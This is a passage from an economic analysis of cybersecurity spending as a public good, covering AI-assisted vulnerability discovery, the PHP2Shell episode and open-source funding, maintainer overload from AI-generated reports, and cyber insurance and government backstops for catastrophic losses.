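AI tools that run on a large platform may be the closest equivalent to the hidden transmitter. An email provider can filter messages for every customer, including clinics that never chose a security product. Suppose an attacker sends the same new kind of phishing message to 100 customers, and the filter has a 3 percent chance of recognizing each one. It then has a 95 percent chance of recognizing at least one, the same as for the workshop with 100 stolen cars, and the provider can block the message for everybody. This assumes that the chances are independent. If the attacker has found a message that fools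 the filter every time, sending more copies doesn't make it easier to catch.

Bono also finds that pooling signals matters more as defenders have more to protect. The model compares how much an extra unit of attacker effort raises the chance of a breach with how much an extra unit of defender effort lowers it. If a company spreads its attention over ten systems and never connects what it sees on one with what it sees on another, this ratio is ten times worse for the company than with one system. If it connects everything, the ratio is no worse than with one. Bono proves this for a single organization and argues, without a proof, that sharing among organizations works similarly. When attackers break into a software supplier and its customers install the tainted product, shared signals can help catch what the attackers do next, but can't prevent the original break-in.

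Restricted access to the strongest AI models has more complicated effects. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding software flaws, through Project Glasswing. By early June they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities (Davison, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, 2026). Other organizations had to wait. In June BT became the first British company to confirm that it had joined (Computer Weekly, *BT looks to strengthen network defences with Project Glasswing*, 2026). *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (Free Press Journal) describes a small number of unnamed Indian organizations getting access that month. In October Anthropic reorganized the program into three levels of access, which Todd presents as an attempt to reach more defenders (*Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting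 AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

Whether outsiders gain from a head start depends mainly on whose software the early users repair. If a software company fixes its own product, all of its customers can install the fix. But outsiders gain little when a bank fixes a program that only it uses, and similar banks without access may become more attractive targets.

The hardest case is a flaw in shared software, because whoever finds it can protect themselves while everyone else waits for a public fix. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public list contained 5,276 confirmed vulnerabilities by early November, but only 217 of them, about 4 percent, had a public fix. Maintainers had more reports than they could easily check. The 4 percent figure may leave out repairs that organizations made to their own private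 code, so it measures what outsiders have received better than what participants have.

The head start didn't create these flaws, and outsiders are worse off only if attackers find them too. Giving everyone access on the same day would have been more equal, but attackers would have had access too. A short head start that produces public repairs is probably better for outsiders than either no search or immediate release, but a long one that mostly produces private repairs is much harder to justify.

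### Which purchases help outsiders

| Purchase | Likely effect on outsiders | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that keep a company's computers from infecting others | Help | Sound theory, few measurements |
| Detection tools whose vendors share what they find | Help | Moore and Clayton measured the cost of not sharing |
| Flaw-finding by companies whose software others use | Helps once customers install the repair | Follows from how software updates work |
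| Private recovery plans and cash reserves | Mostly neutral | Little direct evidence |
| Visible defenses against attackers who choose their targets | May hurt similar organizations | Good for cars, mostly theoretical for computers |
| Early warnings that only subscribers receive | May hurt nonsubscribers while the flaw remains open | Mostly theoretical |

*Cybersecurity breaches and cash holdings* found that after an attack on one firm, other firms in the same industry and area held more cash. The extra cash may help them survive an attack of their own, but it doesn't stop attacks from spreading between firms.

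Gartner doesn't categorize spending this way, so we can't tell from its figures how much of the boom helps outsiders. The spending most likely to help them is on device protection and consumer security software, which together make up about $30 billion, or 12 percent, of the 2026 total. Even in these categories, a tool that keeps attackers out of a supplier's network protects the supplier's customers but may send the attackers to a competitor, putting that competitor's customers in more danger.

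Displacement would cancel the benefit only if it were far greater than it was in Mexico. At the rate Gonzalez-Navarro found, every 100 attacks that visible protection prevented would lead to 18 elsewhere. The clinics did worse because the criminals always carried out two attacks a month, the most they had time for. AI may loosen that limit. If a group can use AI agents to attack all ten clinics at once, one clinic's defenses no longer divert attacks to the others, because the group would attack them anyway. Displacement would then matter less, and the risk of one clinic's computers infecting the others' would matter more.

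## Whether private money reaches the software everyone shares

Zhang and Colby's best example of security work that helps people who paid nothing is the repair of PHP, a free programming language for building websites. The same episode has persuaded many others that shared software is badly underfunded. Both views have some support, since private companies did much of the work that led to the repair, but PHP's own developers had noticed signs of the problem two years earlier and hadn't fixed it.

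Wikipedia and WordPress both run on PHP. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) explains that PHP's often-quoted 70 percent share covers only websites whose server-side language researchers can identify.

### From a warning in 2024 to an emergency patch

In 2024, PHP had its first external security audit in years. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body that funds open-source software, paid for the security firm Quarkslab to spend two months on it. According to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025), a limited budget forced Quarkslab to concentrate on part of the code.

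The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays developers to work on the language, has since published a frank account of what followed the audit, which David (2026) retells in *Check Your PHP Version*. While fixing one of the problems from the audit, a developer under contract to the Foundation noticed signs of another. If PHP ran out of memory at the wrong moment, it could leave half-built data behind and later treat it as valid. The team suspected that an attacker might be able to use this, but nobody found a way, and flaws with clearer consequences took priority.

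The team also couldn't agree on a repair. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) describes the options. One would have broken some existing PHP programs, another would have given attackers a new way to crash or freeze PHP, and a third would have required changes to thousands of extensions that other people maintain. The team made decisions by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so the work stopped and restarted for months.

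In June 2026 OpenAI launched Patch the Planet as part of Daybreak, its cybersecurity program (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*). Patch the Planet gives open-source projects access to security models that OpenAI otherwise restricts (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). The PHP Foundation signed up, and the security firm Calif began an audit on July 30. By August 11, a Calif researcher had shown that the memory problem from 2024 let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits the discovery to Calif's use of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model.

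The cloud security company Wiz found the problem independently on August 19, using its own software and AI models from Google and OpenAI. Within two days it had working attacks on WordPress and Drupal, two popular systems for running websites. Wiz also reported a second flaw, in which a crash can leave PHP using memory that belonged to an earlier visitor's request. The two flaws became known as PHP2Shell.

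PHP's maintainers had fixes ready about ten weeks after Calif's report. OpenAI, Wiz, the web security company Cloudflare and others helped with the research and quietly prepared protections, so large hosting companies could act before attackers knew what to look for.

On October 20 the flaws' catalog numbers leaked onto social media. The Foundation moved the release of the fixes up from October 22 to October 21, but not sooner, because the distributors that package PHP for different operating systems weren't ready. A few hours after the leak, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working, and copies spread after Calif deleted it.

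Some attackers seem to have started before the patches came out. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the release. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) reports that several security companies also saw attempts before the release.

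Governments and companies took websites offline until they could install the patches, but accounts of how many vary widely. Scribner mentions dozens, while Quintin (2026), writing for the digital rights group EFF in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, says a large percentage of sites went down.

The known damage is small compared with the danger. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) wrote at the end of October that the expected wave of mass hacking had not come, although many sites still lacked the patches. Elizabeth Barron, the Foundation's director, said in Reuters' *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026) that the Foundation had no evidence that hackers had succeeded before the disclosure. The attempt Amazon caught is consistent with her statement because it hit a network of decoy systems and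 had no real victim. Researchers also found a third flaw, but Constantin reports in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (2026) that the Foundation left the repair for a routine release because the flaw requires such an unlikely combination of settings.

This result favors the optimists. A program run by an AI company exposed the flaw less than two weeks after the audit began, and website owners could install the fix without paying OpenAI, Calif or Wiz. The companies also had a commercial reason to help, since a discovery this big advertises their products.

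Companies that fix shared software to advertise their tools have less reason to fix obscure software. Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the PHP Foundation, writes in its *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) that many people like to try new security tools on PHP because it is popular. A little-known library used in thousands of other programs may be just as dangerous to leave unrepaired, but fixing it would bring much less publicity.

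### How much of the delay was about money

The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed both the security team's way of making decisions and its lack of resources. The accounts that the PHP Foundation (2026) published in its report for 2025 help in judging the second explanation:

| | 2021–22 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | $712,484 | $478,767 | $683,550 | $730,534 |
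| Donations after fees | $622,211 | $418,669 | $600,440 | $645,191 |
| Spending | $133,285 | $275,181 | $635,487 | $784,376 |
| Unspent money at the end of the period | $488,926 | $632,414 | $597,367 | $458,182 |

The last row is calculated from the others and assumes that the Foundation had no other income. Fees were almost 12 percent of donations in 2025, so stories about the Foundation's income can differ by $85,000 depending on whether they count donations before or after fees.

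These sums are tiny for software this important. For every $100,000 that customers worldwide spent on security in 2025, donors gave the PHP Foundation about 34 cents. But the Foundation held roughly $600,000 throughout 2024, nearly as much as it spent that year. It could have paid a specialist to work on the memory problem for several months, if it had found someone suitable and thought the problem urgent.

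A nonprofit that depends on donations has good reasons to keep a reserve, though. A new engineer might need a year to learn PHP's internals, and paying a permanent salary from a one-time reserve is risky. By the end of 2025, the Foundation's reserve would have covered about seven months of spending. The Foundation had spent $139,000 more than it received to keep its developers while it looked for more donors.

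Barron told Reuters that the PHP Foundation had one full-time staff member and 14 mostly part-time contractors, and called PHP "incredibly underfunded." Counting only the full-time employee understates the paid workforce. The Foundation's contractors wrote about 42 percent of the changes to PHP's core in 2025, so Quintin's description of PHP as dependent on a few volunteers working in their free time is also out of date.

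Besides security work, those contractors added features to the language, managed releases and translated documentation, and one built a library for running AI calculations in PHP. The Foundation might have spent extra donations on more such work while the memory problem remained unfixed.

The stalemate ended once the team had seen working attacks, and the repair became the top priority for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security. The problem had lingered since 2024, but the repair then took only ten weeks, which suggests that the disagreement and the low priority explain much of the delay. Giving one person the authority to choose a repair, or setting a deadline for the choice, would have cost almost nothing.

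But the Foundation had free help during those ten weeks from companies whose engineers are expensive, so that period is not a fair measure of what it could have done alone. With more staff in 2024, it might have tested each possible repair on the most popular extensions to see how much it would break, which could have settled the argument. Money would probably have helped less with proving the danger at that time. According to Wiz, the flaws had survived for more than a decade because exploiting them required complex technical work, and researchers managed it only with the help of AI.

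More money for the Foundation would also not have reached some of the people the repair depended on. Moren (2026) points out in *The one guy who manages most of PHP distribution is a volunteer* that one unpaid person packages PHP for a large share of its users. This is a weakest-link problem, like the clinic on the shared network, because a finished repair doesn't protect users who can't easily install it.

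Private money had reached PHP in another form by then. In May 2026 the PHP Foundation announced a grant from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that pays for open-source security. The grant funded Dusch's full-time post for six months and a new team to help the projects around PHP. In its first month the team scanned more than 300 of the most popular PHP packages and contacted 35 maintainers, who released nearly 100 public fixes. Dusch counted a change that about 200 code repositories needed as a single fix.

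These repairs are public goods, and there are many of them for a month's work. But Dusch wrote in June that there had been little time to help PHP itself. *PHP2Shell Proved PHP Needs Your Money, with Ben Marks*, a November podcast episode from PHP Architect, presents the Foundation's funding as the reason PHP was ready for the emergency. That explanation is better supported for the years of donations that kept experienced developers on PHP's core than for the new team. The team's second engineer, whom Barron (2026) introduced in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*, joined in September, after Calif and Wiz had reported the flaws.

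The list of donors fits what Lerner and Tirole would have predicted. JetBrains, which sells software for writing PHP, sponsored the Foundation's executive director. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, and GoDaddy, which hosts websites, were also among the 15 highest-level sponsors in 2025. Olson's large user is harder to find, because none of the biggest cloud companies or AI developers is on that list, though several of them help PHP in other ways. The number of sponsors fell to 536 in 2025, "substantially less" than the year before, even as donations rose 7 percent, so the Foundation relied on fewer, larger gifts.

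### More reports than maintainers can check

AI has made flaws easier to find, so the people who check reports and write fixes have far more to do. OpenSSL, free software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to receive about nine security reports and inquiries a month. By August 2026 it was receiving about 70, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). If each takes four hours to handle, the work has grown from less than a quarter of a full-time job to almost two full-time jobs.

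At first, the main problem was worthless reports of software flaws. The developers of curl, a free tool that countless devices use to transfer data, paid a bounty to people who found flaws in it. AI made worthless reports convincing and very easy to write, so even a small chance of payment attracted them. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, ended the bounty in January 2026, which removed the reward for careful reports as well as careless ones.

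Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, told Poireault that the problem changed in the spring, when better models began producing many genuine findings. Stenberg now sees value in the tools too. But genuine reports also take time to handle, and many are duplicates. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that the private security mailing list for its core had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

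Between July 1 and the October release, PHP published 15 vulnerabilities and received more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Barron told Reuters that the project was also receiving nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year earlier, with no matching rise in contributors.

Extra searching can even reduce the number of repairs. Suppose a team can check 40 reports a month and receives exactly 40, of which 10 describe serious flaws. It finds all 10. Then a company pays for an AI search that sends the team 60 more reports, five of them serious. If the team can't tell which reports matter without checking them, it will check 40 of the 100 and find an average of six serious flaws, four fewer than before, leaving fewer to be repaired.

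A maintainer's attention is a shared resource, and people who send reports do little of the work of reading them. One remedy is for finders to check their findings first, which helps mostly by reducing the number of reports maintainers have to read. In a pilot for six projects, GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, reduced thousands of findings to 99 checked reports, or about 17 per project.

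AI can also help check reports. Dusch was unsure how many projects would want help with reports, and few asked for it. Maintainers said the reports had improved a lot in recent months, and many were using their own AI agents to confirm them. The agents worked less well for PHP itself, where it is harder to say what counts as an attack, and for complex flaws that the available models couldn't or wouldn't work on. The shortage of attention is therefore worst in the complicated, widely used software where a mistake would do the most harm.

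Customers have begun to notice the same shortage. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's security chief, told Poireault that banks had used advanced AI models to find flaws they weren't equipped to fix. These banks have a reason to pay for repairs, and several companies have started programs to sell or organize that work.

### What the new programs pay for

The programs differ in whether they provide cash, AI models or engineers' time, and in who gets the resulting repairs.

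| Program | Main support | Who can use the repairs | Closest type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing (Anthropic) | Up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in cash donations | Participants first, then everyone if the software's owner releases a fix | Club, sometimes becoming public |
| Daybreak and Patch the Planet (OpenAI) | Restricted AI models and security audits | In PHP's case, selected companies first, then everyone | Club for some weeks, then public |
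| Alpha-Omega (Linux Foundation) | Cash grants from a $12.5 million round | Everyone, once maintainers release them | Public |
| Lightwell (IBM and Red Hat) | $5 billion | Red Hat's business customers | Club, unless the original project adopts the repair |
| Athena (Chainguard) and Akrites (Linux Foundation) | Help with repairing open-source flaws | Everyone, if the repairs go back to the original projects | Public if they do, club if they don't |

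It would be wrong to add these amounts together. Usage credits let people run an AI model without paying. Anthropic values them at the price it charges, but they cost the company less than that to provide, and nobody can spend them on a salary. Credits can help find flaws and draft repairs, but a human maintainer still has to decide whether a repair is safe to release. Anthropic donated only $4 in cash for every $100 of credits, giving $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after hundreds of open-source projects. This may help explain why only 4 percent of the confirmed flaws on Glasswing's public list had a public fix by early November, although the shortage of maintainers would have slowed repairs even with more cash.

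Alpha-Omega's grants are the clearest case of private money paying for public goods. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology companies funded the round that the Linux Foundation announced in March 2026, which *PHP Foundation 2025* (2026) puts at $12.5 million. They formed something close to the consortium of main beneficiaries that Lerner and Tirole thought could reduce free riding. But the money has to cover many projects, and the PHP grant paid for only six months of Dusch's time, so Dusch's job included planning how to pay for the team afterward. Someone who has to look for the next grant after six months will probably choose quick repairs over the slow redesign of old code.

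Lightwell's $5 billion is 400 times the total of that round of grants and more than 6,000 times what the PHP Foundation spent in 2025. Máirín Duffy, an engineer at Red Hat, told Poireault that Lightwell's mission is to meet the needs of the company's business customers when the versions of open-source packages they use are at risk.

Those versions are often old, which makes it harder for the repairs to become public goods. Suppose a bank uses version 2 of a free library that has reached version 5. The maintainers repair a flaw in version 5, but the bank would need months to adapt its systems to that version, so it pays a vendor to repair version 2 instead. The maintainers may not want that repair, because they stopped supporting the old version years ago. Open-source licenses usually allow the bank to share the repaired code, so the vendor is mainly selling quick delivery, testing and support,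 which it can withhold from anyone who doesn't pay.

PHP had the same difficulty. The October patches covered versions 8.2 to 8.5, but the flaws go back as far as version 5.4, which appeared in 2012. A small charity with an old website can download the new version for free but may need to hire a programmer to use it. Banks that run old versions can pay for repairs to them, but such private demand will do little for the charity unless its hosting company handles the problem for all its customers.

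A vendor may still help everyone while it serves its customers. If Red Hat's engineers find that version 5 has the flaw too, reporting it to the maintainers saves Red Hat from carrying its own repair into each new release. Companies that sell support for open-source software have long contributed repairs for this reason. To measure how much Lightwell does for the public, one would have to count the repairs that the original projects accept and measure how much later they reach everyone else than Red Hat's customers.

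The same test applies to the other coalitions. Poireault counts at least five announced within about two months, including one for the financial industry and one that the chip company NVIDIA introduced. Their money will go further if they share findings. If each scans the same popular packages with the same few AI models, they will send maintainers duplicate reports like those Torvalds complained about.

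### Who learns of a flaw first

A repair that ends up free to everyone can begin as a club good. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage process that OpenAI proposed after the PHP emergency for handling serious flaws in widely used software. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and test a repair. Selected organizations then get early warning, followed by governments and then a wider group before the public release. In the last stage, the organizers help users install the patch.

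During the second stage, a security vendor can write a filter that blocks attacks on the flaw. It then has the same reason as iDefense and TippingPoint to want its customers protected before everyone else.

OpenAI's plan tries to limit this by choosing organizations based on whom they protect, how long they need to prepare, and whether they can keep a secret. Maintainers make the final decision. Under these rules, a hosting company that can repair 100,000 small websites in advance should have a better claim than a bank that will protect only itself.

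The PHP case supports early warning within limits. The warning let large hosts prepare, and Whittaker credits it with preventing many break-ins. But each additional organization told about a flaw could leak it, and in this case the secret got out before the distributors had finished. OpenAI has asked for advice on how long early-warning periods should last, and nobody has enough experience with AI-found flaws to answer confidently.

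### What governments supply

Governments pay for some things that no vendor could easily charge for. The leaked PHP catalog numbers came from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which gives each publicly known flaw an identifier so that everyone can refer to it the same way. MITRE, a nonprofit, runs the program under a contract with the US government. Two US agencies maintain related lists. NIST's adds severity scores and other details, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists flaws that attackers are known to have used.

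Anyone can read these catalogs for free, and many commercial security tools, such as vulnerability scanners, depend on them. In April 2025, MITRE's government contract came within a day of expiring before CISA extended it. The security industry was thriving, but it relied on that one contract and had no replacement ready. Growth in private demand had not secured even the public data that vendors needed for their own products.

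In July 2026 the US government started Gold Eagle, which will collect reports of flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure and coordinate the repairs. A central clearinghouse could reduce duplicate reports, which would help maintainers more than another search for flaws. However, the White House said that Gold Eagle would use the government's existing authorities and resources, so better coordination would make the available engineers more productive but wouldn't pay for new ones.

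Besides the 2024 audit, Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency funded 530 hours of engineering to modernize the part of PHP that reads and writes data, and the PHP Foundation lists it first among its highest-level sponsors. German taxpayers receive only a small part of the benefit. If that part is 4 percent, roughly Germany's share of the world economy, a government that counted only its own citizens' gains would fund only work that returned at least $25 to the world for each dollar spent. Funding by a single country therefore has the same weakness as funding by a single large user, although it can reach projects that no company finds useful enough to support.

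### What another dollar would be worth

Advocates of more funding often cite an estimate that open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion. The figure comes from *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024), which estimated what companies would have to spend if the most widely used open-source code disappeared. Rewriting that code once would cost about $4.15 billion. If every company had to write its own copy of each piece it uses, the total would be $8.8 trillion, more than 2,000 times as much. The paper also found that 5 percent of developers had created 96 percent of this value, so losing a few of them could matter a great deal.

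The larger figure, $8.8 trillion, assumes that if free code vanished, each company would rewrite all the code it uses. More likely, companies would buy commercial products, share the cost of replacements or do without some of the software. The figure is best read as a sign of how much duplicate work companies avoid by sharing code. Like any total, it doesn't show what the next dollar of security funding would be worth.

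The value of adding engineers to PHP can be estimated roughly, though some of the numbers have to be guesses. Suppose two more engineers would have cost $600,000 over the two years before the emergency, and that 500,000 website operators each lost an extra hour, worth $50, because the repair was an emergency rather than a routine update. Their combined loss is $25 million. Hiring the engineers would then have been worthwhile for the operators as a group if it had raised the chance of a routine repair by at least 2.4 percentage points, but no single operator would have spent $600,000 to save $50.

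If only 50,000 operators lost an hour, the engineers would have needed to raise that chance by 24 percentage points. That is much less certain for a team that already had several possible repairs and couldn't agree on one. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out other flaws the engineers might have fixed in those two years and the chance that attackers would have found this one first.

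## Why demand falls short when losses exceed what any buyer would bear

Each PHP user had too little at stake to pay for a repair alone. A company that could cause a catastrophe may also spend too little on security, even if it could lose everything it owns, because the damage it could do is far larger than that.

### Harm beyond what a company can pay

Lawyers call people "judgment proof" if they can't pay the full damages that a court awards. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects decisions about safety. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat that accident like one that causes $30,000 of harm, since $30,000 is all they can lose.

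Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, perhaps because attackers could use its software to shut down power grids. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. The company can lose at most the $10 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $100 million a year.

A safeguard that halved the risk would save society $5 billion a year on average but save the company only $50 million. If the safeguard cost $200 million a year, the company would turn it down, even though it would save society $25 for every dollar spent. The company bears only one cent of every dollar of harm, so it pays only for safeguards that save society at least $100 per dollar spent.

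In the Gordon–Loeb model, a firm spends more when its possible losses double, but this company's exposure is $100 million a year whether the damage would be $20 billion or $1 trillion. AI could therefore make the worst attacks far more destructive without increasing the company's security budget.

The company may also do too much of the activity that creates the danger. If the software earns $300 million a year, selling it is profitable despite the $10 billion in expected harm. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

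Whether the company buys the safeguard depends partly on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If the safeguard cost $80 million, the company would reject it under strict liability, because buying it would save only $50 million. Under a negligence rule that required the safeguard, the company would buy it, because doing so would remove the whole $100 million exposure. If the safeguard cost $200 million, the company would reject it under either rule.

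### Why insurance doesn't close the gap

In theory, insurance could restore the missing incentive. An insurer responsible for the full $1 trillion would have to charge at least $10 billion a year, and it could offer a $5 billion discount for the safeguard that halves the risk. But the company has little reason to buy the policy, because 99 percent of the premium would cover damage it would never have to pay for.

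A law could require coverage, as most US states do for drivers. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements may shut out people who have few assets but whose activities are worth allowing. They also weaken the incentive to be careful if insurers can't observe how careful a customer is. An insurer can more easily check whether a company requires a second proof of identity at login than whether its staff take overnight alerts seriously.

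Someone would also have to be able to pay the claims. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $10 million in a year. It expects to pay $100 million a year in claims. If the losses are independent, claims will exceed $200 million in fewer than two years out of a thousand, so the insurer needs only a modest reserve.

Now suppose the firms all depend on the same cloud service, which has a 1 percent chance of failing and causing every firm's loss at once. Expected claims are still $100 million, but the insurer needs access to $10 billion. If investors charge 5 percent a year to keep that money available, the insurer pays them $500 million a year, five times the expected claims. Each firm would have to pay about $600,000 a year to cover an expected loss of $100,000, and many would go without insurance.

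Dependence on a few suppliers makes this a practical problem. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and the London School of Economics, described by Hinton (2026) in *Swiss Re*, reports that three companies controlled 70 percent of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024. It concludes that extreme cyber losses exceed what private companies can carry. Swiss Re would benefit if governments covered the worst losses and left it the rest, but the Geneva Association (2024), an insurance research group, reached a similar conclusion. It estimates that insurers pass about half of their cyber premiums to reinsurers, far more than in other lines of business.

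Munich Re, another reinsurer, put cyber premiums worldwide at about $15 billion in 2024. Leader's Edge's *Backstopping Losses* cites a US Government Accountability Office report in which estimates for one severe incident range from $2.8 billion to $1 trillion, or from about two months of those premiums to more than 60 years. This comparison overstates the burden on insurers, because they have capital besides premiums and much of the damage would be uninsured. But it is very hard for them to decide how much capital to hold when the estimates differ by a factor of more than 350.

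Investors outside the insurance industry could supply some of the money. The Swiss Re study recommends insurance-linked securities, which pay investors a return unless a specified disaster happens. They work well for hurricanes partly because a hurricane rarely affects an investor's other holdings. A cyberattack that shut down payment systems might also cause stocks to fall, so investors would probably demand a higher return.

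### What policies leave out

Insurers limit their exposure by excluding some of the largest risks. War exclusions are standard, but BENS (2024), a group of business executives concerned with national security, notes that attackers' hidden ties to governments make them hard to apply. The drug company Merck lost about $1.4 billion in the 2017 NotPetya attack, which the US government blamed on Russia. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the war exclusion in Merck's property policies didn't apply. By then Lloyd's of London had told its insurers to write more specific exclusions. Since March 2023, their cyber-only policies have had to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

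Exclusions for AI are newer and mostly concern a different kind of policy. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI from general liability insurance. The broadest covers bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Insurers have been able to use the clauses since January 2026, according to *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026). More insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use them, but Jergler reports that it may take time to learn how many customers lose coverage.

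Other policies don't mention AI at all, which could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging coverage, so Marsh has an interest in keeping exclusions narrow.

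Insurance exclusions could increase demand for security tools, since a company that can't pass a loss to an insurer has more reason to prevent it. But this holds only for losses up to the value of the company. For larger losses, an exclusion removes the insurer, the one party that might have insisted on more protection, and leaves the victims with nobody to pay them.

### A government backstop

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurance against terrorism almost disappeared, and Congress created a program in which the government shares the largest losses. According to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), the program pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies an act of terrorism and insured losses across the industry reach $200 million. Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its eligible premiums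 from the previous year, and the government pays 80 percent of losses above that. The program covers up to $100 billion a year in total.

An insurer with $1 billion in eligible premiums and $2.2 billion in claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $2 billion, for a total of $600 million. The government would pay the other $1.6 billion.

The program is a poor fit for a cyber catastrophe. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* notes that Congress designed it for physical terrorism. An ordinary criminal attack wouldn't qualify, however much damage it did. The Treasury has modeled an attack on Virginia data centers that causes $14.6 billion in insured losses, and *TRIA has never paid a claim* (Recamara, 2026) reports that 88 percent of those losses fall in a category the program wasn't designed to handle. Even if all the damage from the company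 in the example were eligible, the program's $100 billion limit would cover only a tenth of it.

Congress is close to renewing the program but hasn't settled the cyber question. The House passed an extension in June 2026 that largely repeats the 2019 law. On September 28, the Senate passed a different version, which would extend the program from the end of 2027 to 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Senator Elizabeth Warren supported renewal but called cyber risk unfinished business (Recamara, 2026, *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business*).

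A separate backstop for cyber catastrophes has been discussed for years but is still a proposal. The Treasury and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, began assessing the idea in June 2022. By 2024 they had moved from asking whether a federal response was warranted to asking what form it should take, according to the Federal Insurance Office (2024). In June 2025 the research organization RAND found enough justification to explore federal support and proposed collecting better data on incidents (Livesay, 2025, *RAND proposes federal cyber insurance data repository*).

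A government backstop mainly determines who pays after a disaster. It could even reduce prevention if insurers stopped asking customers to be careful because the government would cover most of the loss. To increase defense, the government would have to attach conditions, such as tested backups, to the coverage it supports.

### Operators with little to spend

When water utilities, hospitals and local governments fail, they can also do far more harm to others than to themselves. Suppose a water utility serves 10,000 people and earns $5 million a year. If an attack stops the water for a week, the utility loses about $96,000 in sales, plus the cost of repairs. If running water is worth $50 a day to each resident, residents lose $3.5 million. If the utility spends 1 percent of its revenue on security, as the smallest companies in the IANS survey do, its security budget is $50,000 a year, half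 the price of the security tool in the earlier example.

Many water systems lack even inexpensive protection. In May 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that more than 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated basic requirements for assessing risks and planning for emergencies, though the inspected systems may not be typical. Some still used default passwords. Changing a password costs almost nothing, so money can't be the whole explanation. A small utility may have nobody responsible for security.

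A hospital's failure can harm patients who have never been there. After a ransomware attack disrupted Scripps Health in San Diego in 2021, researchers at the University of California San Diego studied two nearby emergency departments that the attackers hadn't touched. The departments activated their emergency stroke teams 103 times during the four-week attack phase, compared with 59 in the four weeks before. Neither department could have prevented this increase by buying better security for itself.

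Vendors do sell to some of these organizations at a discount, as the optimists predict. In 2024 Microsoft offered small rural hospitals up to 75 percent off its security products. At many small hospitals, though, staff time is probably harder to find than software.

Federal support shrank in 2025 while the security market boomed. The staff of CISA, which offers free vulnerability scans and advice to these organizations, fell from about 3,400 to about 2,400 during the year. Its main grant program for state and local governments offered about $375 million in 2023 and $92 million in 2025. An equal split among the country's roughly 90,000 local governments, including school and water districts, would have given each about $4,200 in 2023 and $1,000 in 2025.

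The government also stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which had given state and local governments free warnings about attacks. In October 2025 the nonprofit that runs the center began charging for membership, which made the warnings a club good, available only to members who pay. The governments least able to defend themselves are the most likely to drop out. Growing private sales of security products do almost nothing for towns that can't afford to replace the free service.

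### Reputation, rules and large customers

Companies spend on safety to protect their reputations as well as to avoid legal liability. A breach that costs a company $1 million in damages might drive away customers worth $50 million, so concern for its reputation can make it spend far more than liability alone would justify. That concern adds less incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because the $10 billion company's value already includes its reputation. If damages would take the full $10 billion, harm to its reputation can't increase the loss.

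Large customers can overcome this limit by threatening the company with a certain loss now instead of a possible one later. If a customer that brings in $250 million a year in profit refuses to renew without the $200 million safeguard, the company will install it. But the customer has to care enough to insist, and it will usually ask for protection against its own losses.

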